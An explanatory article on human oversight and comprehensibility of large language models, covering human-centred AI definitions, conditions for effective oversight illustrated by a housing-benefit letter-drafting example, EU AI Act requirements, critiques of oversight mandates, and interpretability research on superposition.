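# Human oversight and comprehensibility of large language models in human-centred AI

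## What do oversight and comprehensibility mean in human-centred AI?

Human-centred AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence systems around human needs, values and control. Its supporters want AI to strengthen people's abilities and stay under human direction, and they object to judging a system by accuracy, speed and cost alone. The phrase was in print by 1999, but the definitions researchers now cite date from 2019 and later. Stanford University opened an institute under the name in 2018, and companies such as IBM and European Union institutions have since adopted the idea.

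The literature on human-centred AI repeatedly calls for oversight and comprehensibility. Oversight is deliberate human monitoring of an AI system, with the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. The person who has that task is the overseer. Comprehensibility is how far the people concerned can understand what a system does, why, and where it fails. Each is of little use without the other, because an overseer who cannot tell a good output from a bad one does not know when to intervene, and a user who sees a fault but cannot stop the system can only watch. Both demands were easier to meet with the AI of 2019 than with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

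### Purposes, values and properties

The pairing of oversight and comprehensibility comes from a literature review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), which sorts the elements of human-centred AI into purposes, values and properties. The purposes are augmentation (helping people do more), AI autonomy and automation. The values relate to ethics, safety and performance. The properties, or features that a human-centred system should have, are oversight, comprehension and integrity.

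This scheme counts autonomy and automation among the legitimate purposes, so a system that acts largely on its own can still be human-centred if its values and properties make up for it. The scheme also treats comprehension as a property of the system, which is odd because understanding happens in a person. The same system can be clear to the engineer who built it and baffling to the patient whose treatment depends on it. Oversight also depends on people, since somebody has to actually watch the system. Both words describe a system in relation to particular people, so calling a system comprehensible leaves open who can understand it.

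Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou had good reason to want a scheme. Their earlier conference paper, *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023), started with 215 records from the Scopus database of scientific literature and kept 109 after screening abstracts and then full texts. About two in three of those 109 papers did not define human-centred AI. The definitions in the rest overlapped considerably but stressed different things. In its own synthesis, the conference paper says that the approach seeks to "augment human capabilities while maintaining human control over AI systems".

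In 2023 the two central concepts were augmentation and control. By 2025 augmentation had become one of three purposes, and the closest term to control in the list of properties was oversight. Oversight is weaker than control, as when a pilot watches the autopilot instead of flying by hand. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, makes the difference explicit by placing systems on a spectrum from guaranteed human oversight to complete human control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examined when oversight is effective, because earlier work had assigned responsibility for oversight without settling that question.

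### The ideas behind the scheme

The most widely used definition in the 2023 sample comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Older accounts of automation put human control and machine control at opposite ends of a single scale, so more automation meant less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, instead put automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can have high levels of both. A design can fail by combining high automation with little human control, or heavy human control with little automation. Shneiderman also accepts that some situations call for full human control and others for full computer control.

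A lift has the favoured combination of high automation and high human control. It runs its motor, brakes and doors without help, while the passenger chooses the floor and can hold the door or sound the alarm. This example proves that more automation need not mean less control, but not that every system can have high levels of both. A lift can because its task is narrow and its designers could list in advance everything it might do. Shneiderman calls such machines "active appliances", and they are defined by the well-understood limits of their task.

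The scheme also draws on the phrase "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable designs", which appears in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), a later summary of the same work. Shneiderman separates two goals of AI research, imitating human behaviour and building useful applications. He argues that designers go wrong when they carry the habits of the first goal into the second and make machines that resemble people where comprehensible, predictable and controllable ones would serve users better. Of the three adjectives, "predictable" most directly connects oversight to comprehensibility, because people need at least a rough idea of what a system will do next in order to steer it.

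In 2019, Wei Xu, a human-factors researcher, called for AI that is "explainable, comprehensible, useful, and usable", along with ethical design and technology that reflects human intelligence more fully. This last aim is hard to reconcile with Shneiderman's position, and the disagreement continues. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) describes AI systems as both tools and possible collaborators and insists that humans keep final authority, but also reports the objection of Shneiderman and others that talk of "teammates" puts that authority at risk. The disagreement also matters for comprehensibility, because people who meet a system that talks like a colleague will tend to reason about it as they would about a colleague, and so may misjudge where it fails.

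Xu's current list of nine principles includes human controllability, which covers people's ability to understand, influence, oversee and override a system. Xu thus treats understanding as part of control, whereas Schmager and colleagues list comprehension and oversight side by side.

In 2019, the computer scientist Mark Riedl defined human-centred AI by two capacities. An AI system should understand people, including the social norms of their culture, and it should help people understand it by giving explanations that a non-expert can follow. Chatbots can be much better at the first than the second. They respond well to a vague, misspelt, half-joking request, but the user may still have no idea how the chatbot produced the reply.

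The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI reached the same conclusion through law and ethics. Its 2019 guidelines are based on the moral status of human beings and a commitment to use AI for the common good, and their list of requirements begins with human agency and oversight. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned these ideas into regulation. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* describes the Act as focused on transparency, explainability and people's ability to understand and control AI systems.

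Shneiderman recommends human control largely because it improves performance, along with people's skill and sense of responsibility. That argument would weaken if experiments showed that human intervention made results worse. Such a finding would not undermine the European argument from dignity and rights, because a person may have a claim to understand and contest a decision even when the machine is usually right.

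### Four words for understanding

Writers on AI use transparency, interpretability, explainability and comprehensibility almost interchangeably. Xu's list, for example, has one entry for "transparency and explainability". The example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a statistical model helps to distinguish the terms.

Transparency is openness about the system. A bank is transparent if it tells applicants that a model scores them and publishes what data went into the model. Interpretability means that a person can follow the model's calculation. A scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment is interpretable, because anyone can redo the sum.

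Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network, which has far too many interacting numbers for anyone to redo the calculation. Explainability then means that people can still account for a particular output in some other way. For example, a second program might change the applicant's details one at a time and report that the missed payment contributed most to the rejection. Comprehensibility concerns what people end up knowing. A loan officer comprehends the model in the sense that oversight requires if they know it is inaccurate for people who have recently moved to the country and therefore check those files by hand.

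A system can have one of these qualities and lack the others. Anyone can download the numbers that make up open models such as Llama and Mistral, which makes these models quite transparent, but reading the numbers reveals almost nothing about why a model gave a certain answer. An explanation can also be accurate but useless to the person who receives it, or clear but false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually caused the output. Faithful explanations are much harder to produce than merely plausible ones.

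Di Fede, Alrabie and Andolina, in *Human-Centered LLM* (2026), criticise current explanation methods because they tend to reflect what developers regard as an explanation, and so help the people who build models more than the people who use them. Inspecting the software therefore cannot establish that it is comprehensible, and somebody has to test it with the loan officers.

### How a language model produces text

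A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot produces an answer by repeating this computation.

The software first cuts the user's request, or prompt, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The lists that it computes along the way are its activations. The fixed numbers that govern the arithmetic, often many billions of them, are its weights. At the end the model produces one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

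p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, the highest-scoring token's probability rises to about 87 per cent. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. It repeats the whole process for each new token, so a 400-token answer takes 400 rounds.

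Because the model samples tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different answers, but chat windows usually show only one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that this design can hide the randomness from users and make it hard to judge how much to trust a reply. Randomness is the smaller part of the problem, however. Even if an operator lowers the temperature until the model nearly always picks its top-scoring token, users still cannot foresee what the answer will be or whether it will be true.

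The weights come from training, which Di Fede and colleagues divide into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of web pages, encyclopaedia articles, books and scientific papers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Instruction tuning continues this process on pairs of requests and suitable responses. Training on human feedback follows. In a widely used method, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

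No one writes a rule for answering a question about tenancy law, for example. What the model has learned about the subject is spread across its weights, so an overseer has no rulebook to consult, and the activations are hard to read because no designer assigned them meanings. The feedback stage adds a further complication because it pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer, and raters can prefer a wrong answer. Di Fede and colleagues add that good human feedback is expensive and subjective.

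Much of the human-centred framework took shape before large language models were in wide use. Schmager and colleagues ran the search for their 2023 review on 7 July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Researchers at the time were more typically concerned with classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels.

A classifier might read chest X-rays and return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" with a score. A hospital can run it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, count the false positives and false negatives, and set a score below which a radiologist must look at the image. The overseer accepts or rejects one label, and an explanation can be a highlighted patch of lung.

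Little of this applies to a chatbot. The classifier has two possible outputs, whereas a chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible answers that are 100 tokens long. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test in advance. A single answer may also be right in its first paragraph and wrong in its third, so "accept or reject" poorly describes the overseer's task.

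Problems can begin before there is any output to check, because the user of a language model has to specify the task in words, whereas a classifier's designers fix its task in advance. Ziems and colleagues and Di Fede and colleagues both draw on a 2024 study by Subramonyam and others, who named this difficulty the "gulf of envisioning". Users may not know what the model can do, how to put their intention into a prompt, or what the result will look like. Judged by Shneiderman's three adjectives, a chatbot is fairly controllable in the sense that its user can stop it, rephrase the request or edit the result. Its weak point is predictability, so users control it mostly by trial and error.

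### Which humans?

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, objects to the term "human-centred AI". In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which a device appears to do some of their cognitive labour. This includes using an abacus or an alarm clock. On this definition, all AI has humans at its centre because none of it works without them, so "human-centred" does not distinguish one kind of AI from another. The question to ask is how the relationship affects the people in it.

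Guest distinguishes three kinds of technology use. Enhancement is beneficial and can build skill, replacement is neutral, and displacement is harmful, erodes skill and hides the labour of others. The same device can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. For example, a calculator harmlessly replaces mental arithmetic for an adult who can already add, but displaces it for a child who has not yet learned.

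Guest classes the use of language models for essay writing as displacement, with the hidden labour at its maximum. The output depends on programmers, people whose writing became training data without their knowledge, and badly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, who refine what the models produce. Guest compares this to the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a person hidden inside. Guest uses "human in the loop" to mean that hidden person, whereas most writing on oversight uses it to mean a supervisor with authority.

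Defenders of the approach can answer that the better recent work does consider the human labour behind the models. Ziems and colleagues list data workers first among the people involved in human-centred language models, ahead of developers and users. They include annotators, moderators who view disturbing material, and people whose online writing is used as training data, and they call these contributions undervalued and underprotected. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) likewise treats poor working conditions in data annotation as an ethical concern of human-centred AI. The field's preference for augmentation over replacement is also close to Guest's preference for enhancement over displacement.

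Guest's verdict on language models also looks too sweeping by Guest's own method. If the calculator's effect depends on who uses it, a chatbot's should too. A student who has a chatbot write an essay and learns nothing fits the description of displacement. But Di Fede and colleagues report research in which language models suggested phrases to people who cannot speak and rely on communication devices. This could save them time and effort, which looks much more like enhancement.

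Guest rejects the idea that the arithmetic inside neural networks is uniquely unknowable. Engineers can indeed write out every multiplication, but an overseer could not tell from the full list which prompt will produce an invented court case. Guest nearly concedes this with a comparison to a road network, where the driver knows the route but an outsider could hardly guess it.

The criticism of human-centred AI that holds up best is that "human" is vague. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* finds that prominent texts in the field appeal to "the human" without examining the idea, and tend to assume a universal, individual figure. This vagueness matters in practice for oversight and comprehensibility. The rankings that train a reward model come from particular people following particular instructions, and Ziems and colleagues note that the values behind those instructions often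 come from project managers and paying clients. Their decisions partly explain why a model favours a certain kind of answer, but an overseer can't see those decisions in the finished system.

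## What does a person need in order to oversee an AI system?

A public office that uses a language model will usually have a member of staff check its output before it reaches the public. Suppose a housing-benefit office buys a system that reads each application and drafts a letter to the applicant that grants or refuses the benefit, states the weekly amount and gives reasons. A caseworker reads the draft and can approve, edit or reject it, and no letter goes out without the caseworker's approval. The office expects each caseworker to handle 90 letters in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which allows five minutes per letter.

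Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, because the system cannot finish its task until a person acts. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system would send the letters itself while the caseworker monitored them and stopped any that looked wrong. A caseworker who clicks "approve" out of habit protects applicants no better than one who has stopped watching, although the first arrangement seems safer because an absent caseworker only delays the letters. Both terms describe a person's place in the workflow, not whether that person can do the job.

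### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz of Saarland University and colleagues, assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk and derives four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. The overseer must have an available action that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and go through with it (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). All four come in degrees, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much of each is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts.

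The "reject" button may not give the caseworker causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. The payment software might act on the model's decision overnight, before the caseworker sees the letter announcing it. The caseworker could then change the wording of a refusal but not the decision itself. Or a rejected draft might go back to the same model, which returns the same decision in new words. Someone has to trace what happens after the click to find out whether the button does anything. Even if it does block the decision, the caseworker can only stop that one letter and can't change the model, so the same mistake can turn up in tomorrow's batch.

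Epistemic access is weaker. It requires knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. Suppose the model mistakes an applicant's annual bonus for monthly income. The draft letter states the wrong figure in fluent official prose, compares it with the correct threshold and refuses the claim. Nothing in the letter looks odd, because the refusal would be correct if the figure were right. To catch the mistake, the caseworker has to find the payslip in the file, which might take fifteen minutes, but the office has allowed only five.

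Reading the system's decision first makes matters worse, because a caseworker who has already seen the refusal looks at the payslip with a refusal in mind. Sterz and colleagues describe the same effect in court, where a judge who sees a high risk score becomes more alert to facts that fit it. One remedy they mention is to show overseers the output only after they have made up their own minds. In the benefits office, caseworkers would then have to do by hand the work that the system was supposed to save them.

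Much of a person's self-control depends on working conditions rather than character. The paper gives the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. Checking a stream of letters that are nearly always right has much the same effect. It is even rational to shift attention away from a reliable system, and after a long run without bad consequences the habit can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". The caseworker may well have self-control at nine in the morning and lack it by mid-afternoon, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse.

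As for intentions, most caseworkers presumably want applicants to get what they are owed, but they also want to meet the target of 90 letters. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, which arises when the person who uses a system to get work done is also supposed to guard against its faults. If the office also demands a written justification for every override but none for an approval, a caseworker who suspects an error but can't prove it has a good reason to approve the letter.

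Caseworkers may therefore have causal power over single letters, but the other three conditions are unmet or doubtful, mostly because of the office's decisions about time, targets and paperwork. Training would help caseworkers recognise typical errors, but it would not give them the ten minutes they lack.

### Where comprehensibility comes in

In their list of factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues match measures that make a system easier to understand with epistemic access and none of the other three conditions. An overseer with an excellent explanation may still be exhausted or have a stop button that doesn't work. Epistemic access can also come from expertise in the subject, practice on examples of the system's past errors, and software that selects which outputs most need human review.

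The paper also allows overseers to be ignorant of a good deal, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. The caseworker doesn't need to know anything about weights and activations. To catch the bonus error, it would help to know that the model tends to misread irregular income, and to be able to click on any figure in the letter and see the payslip line it came from. That might shorten the check from fifteen minutes to one. But it wouldn't reveal omissions. If the model overlooked a medical certificate that would have changed the decision, the letter contains no figure to click on. The caseworker therefore also needs a list of the documents the model read, so comprehensibility here includes the input as well as the output.

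Causal power, epistemic access and self-control match a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an outcome if they could affect it, knew enough about it and controlled their own actions. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up their proposal as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", though they do not offer it as a theory of legal liability. On this account, a caseworker at the benefits office who had no practical way of knowing that the income figure was wrong is not morally responsible for the refusal, even though their name is on the letter.

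### From one overseer to an organisation

The four conditions describe an individual, but the caseworker's troubles come largely from outside that person. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole organisation. It grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and it separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over the task layer, along with their own goals, tools and rules.

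These layers consist of roles, and one person can hold several. In the benefits office, the caseworker both uses and oversees the system within the same five minutes. Listing who holds each role in the two layers makes it clear that the office has given the caseworker a second job but no time for it. This matters because, as Gaube and colleagues stress, an organisation has to choose people for oversight and train them.

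An overseer monitors the AI system, assesses risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then checks the effects and starts again. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Each of these conditions can fail separately, and each failure has its own remedy. If the payslip is three screens away, the office should put it next to the draft. If it is there but caseworkers overlook it, the software could highlight the income line. If they see the line but misread it, they need training. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the time available and have acceptable drawbacks.

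Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer tries to tell real signals from noise. A little arithmetic shows why this is a useful way to look at it. Let b be the share of drafts that are wrong, h the share of wrong drafts that the caseworker catches and corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that the caseworker changes for the worse. The share of wrong letters that go out is then

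b(1 − h) + (1 − b)f

Without the caseworker it would be b. Oversight therefore reduces errors only if

h / f > (1 − b) / b

Suppose 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and the caseworker corrects 60 per cent of those. The caseworker then reduces the number of wrong letters only if they spoil fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the correct drafts. If the supplier improves the model so that only 1 per cent of drafts are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. In practice, many needless changes only waste time, so the limits an office faces would be looser than these. But overseers of better models still need to be more discerning, and they get less practice at finding errors.

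The framework distinguishes three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when the software can't read a scanned form and passes the application to a caseworker. Error detection means finding faults in output that the system presents as finished, like the misread bonus. In synergy, people rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. If a caseworker satisfies the inequality above, the pair does better than the model alone, but synergy also requires the pair to do better than a caseworker working without the model.

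Synergy is possible in some narrow settings. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which a classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one label, that label is used without human input. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and on certain tasks people who choose from the restricted set are more accurate than those who don't. The method needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't work for writing letters. The benefits office could still use it to sort claims into "grant", "refuse" and "ask for more evidence", and use the language model only to write the letter afterwards.

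Gaube and colleagues also argue that most organisations need at least three kinds of oversight, working at different speeds. In the benefits office they might look like this:

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | One draft letter at a time | Edit or reject the draft |
| Systemic | Data analyst, with the supplier | Error and refusal rates across thousands of letters | Change the instructions to the model, have it retrained, or take some types of claim away from it |
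| Compliance | Legal officer | Complaints, audits and records of overrides | Order corrections or suspend the system |

To an analyst, the misread bonuses would appear as a rise in refusals among people with irregular pay. No single caseworker would see that pattern, because each handles only a few such cases and may miss the error in all of them. But the analyst will never notice that a particular applicant has been wronged. Oversight therefore needs people at both levels, and a caseworker who finds a strange error must have a way to report it upwards.

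Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers could each assume the other was handling a problem. These trials suggest that the template exposes gaps in written oversight plans. They did not test whether organisations that use it cause less harm, which is how the framework defines effective oversight.

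### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this into legal duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that category. One covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, if product-safety law requires an outside assessment. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that point 5(a) of that list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives an application for a public benefit as an example of a case where people may be unable to find out why a system made its decision, or whether it treated the applicant unfairly.

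According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems that has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The supplier of the benefits system therefore could not avoid that classification merely by arguing that the caseworker takes the decision and the model only makes suggestions. Another firm, Freshfields, finds that the examples in the guidelines consistently treat a system as high-risk if it materially influences decisions about people. The Act does exempt some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but their providers must document that assessment and register the system. A model that only rewrites a caseworker's own decision in polite prose would have a much stronger claim to the exemption than one that proposes the refusal.

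Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. Providers must also supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so the benefits office could receive clear instructions that its caseworkers never read.

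Article 14 deals with oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider can either build them in or specify them for the deployer to put in place. They must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

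- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

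Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of the Act with their four conditions. Understanding and interpreting correspond to epistemic access, and overriding and stopping correspond to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart because the law regulates conduct, not motives, although heavy fines give organisations a reason to take the task seriously. Sterz and colleagues also found that Article 14 does not mention understanding the system's input. The caseworker needs that understanding to notice the overlooked medical certificate. The article names automation bias but not other psychological hazards, such as exhaustion. The duty concerns awareness of that bias, so an office could meet it by warning caseworkers every week and still leave their target at 90 letters a day. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether the duty to provide "necessary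 support" includes time.

One overseer is enough for most uses, including decisions to refuse housing benefit. The Act requires more than one only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control.

Oversight under the Act is also meant to be a last line of defence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14's aim of dealing with risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", such as those on accuracy, data governance and risk management. A provider therefore misreads the law if it delivers an unreliable model and relies on caseworkers to catch the errors.

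None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For example, the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

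The benefits office may have even longer to comply. A system already in service on the starting date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that installed its letter-writing model in 2026 and made no significant design changes could therefore run it for almost four years before Article 14 applied. Until then, the Act's main requirement for the caseworker's knowledge is a general duty to promote "AI literacy" among staff, which the European Union weakened in the same regulation. Employers must now take measures to support literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

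### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks rules that require human oversight can leave the public worse off. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world that either restrict fully automated decisions or call for human discretion and oversight. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests otherwise, since people often follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. If so, the rules create a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system and defend it by pointing to the human who checks every decision.

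The rules also shift blame to the caseworker, because when a wrongful refusal comes to light, the agency and the supplier can say that a caseworker approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues cite both Green and Elish when they warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control and turn overseers into scapegoats. The caseworker would not deserve the blame under Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, because he or she lacked the knowledge to prevent the error. Sterz and colleagues also repeat an irony noted by earlier critics, that organisations often buy AI systems to improve on fallible human judgement and then appoint the same fallible humans to supervise them.

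An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's doubts. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

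At least two of the four conditions seem to have failed in that experiment. Putting the company first is a failure of intentions. Treating fair and unfair advice alike suggests a lack of epistemic access, which is to be expected because discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions and is rarely visible in a single recommendation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on real-time overseers to stop discrimination, but much weaker evidence against relying on an analyst who compares the outcomes for men and women every month. It also provides little evidence about errors that are visible in a single case, such as a misread payslip.

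There is some encouraging evidence from social services about errors of that kind. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers at an American child-welfare hotline, who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to display wrong scores in some cases. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could also learn about the case from the call itself and from other records. A caseworker who sees only the draft letter has much less to check it against.

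Green proposes an institutional remedy. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public should be able to examine both. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford who co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also starts from the finding that overseers are unreliable, but he keeps them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions should be built on the expectation that office-holders will fail. Democracies limit terms of office, require officials to give reasons, let groups make important decisions and allow courts to review them. Overseers of AI could work under similar rules. In the benefits office, caseworkers might rotate out of letter-checking after some weeks, a colleague might decide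 a sample of the same claims without seeing the draft, and applicants might appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision.

Laux's answer meets the criticism that oversight rules assume infallible people. It is less convincing on legitimation, because an agency can point to an elaborate system of checks to justify using an AI system as easily as it can point to a single caseworker, and more persuasively. Green's demand for evidence before adoption addresses that problem directly, but Article 14 does not require an agency to show how many errors its overseers catch. The benefits office could easily collect this evidence by adding some drafts with known mistakes and some known to be correct to the daily batch, then counting how many flawed drafts the caseworkers stopped and how many correct ones they introduced errors into.

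## Why is it hard to see how a language model reaches an answer?

Planting errors would let the benefits office measure how often its caseworkers catch mistakes, but not find out why the model makes them. Suppose the office wants to know why the model treated an annual bonus as monthly income in a draft letter. The model's calculation is hard to read, even for the engineers who built it. The developer also doesn't publish everything it knows about the model's training and testing. Even if the office's staff had the full calculation and every internal document, they might lack the expertise to use them. Researchers call all of this opacity, which means lacking access to the process that produces a system's output, or not understanding it.

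The three problems are worth separating because they have different remedies. A law can make a company describe its training data, but it can't make a neural network readable. A breakthrough in reading networks would be little help to a caseworker who never sees the results.

### More concepts than neurons

The layers of a neural network consist of neurons, which each compute one number from the numbers in the previous layer. The obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. If one neuron had a high value whenever the text was about income, and another whenever it was about a month, an engineer could monitor both and catch the misread bonus.

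Researchers tried this and found many polysemantic neurons, which are neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay introduction from 2023, describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

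The standard explanation comes from the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network with one neuron per concept could hold only as many concepts as it has neurons. It can hold far more if each concept corresponds to a pattern across several neurons, which researchers call a feature. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 sequel to the same introduction, gives the example of a network in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this network gains nothing, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

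Because of this packing, the presence of one feature affects the measurements of others, which is easiest to see with two neurons and five features. If the two neurons' values are coordinates on a sheet of paper, each feature is an arrow of length 1. Only two arrows can be at right angles, but five fit if they point 72 degrees apart. Later layers can check for a feature by measuring how far the activation points in that feature's direction. When only one feature is present, this measurement is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the direction being checked. If only feature A is present, A measures 1, its two neighbours measure 0.31, and the other two measure −0.81. Any cut-off between 0.31 and 1 therefore identifies A correctly.

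Now suppose that A and C, which are 144 degrees apart, are both present. Their arrows add up, so A and C measure only 0.19 each, while B, which is absent but lies between them, measures 0.62. The network would detect B and miss A and C. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is roughly true of language, since a passage about housing benefit rarely involves Korean grammar. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016. The model can work despite that much interference, but a person who looks at a single neuron sees fragments of many features.

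In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped to propose superposition, argued that the field had misread its evidence. On his account, the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Other neurons come to detect related things. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With the help of current AI tools, he now reckons about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

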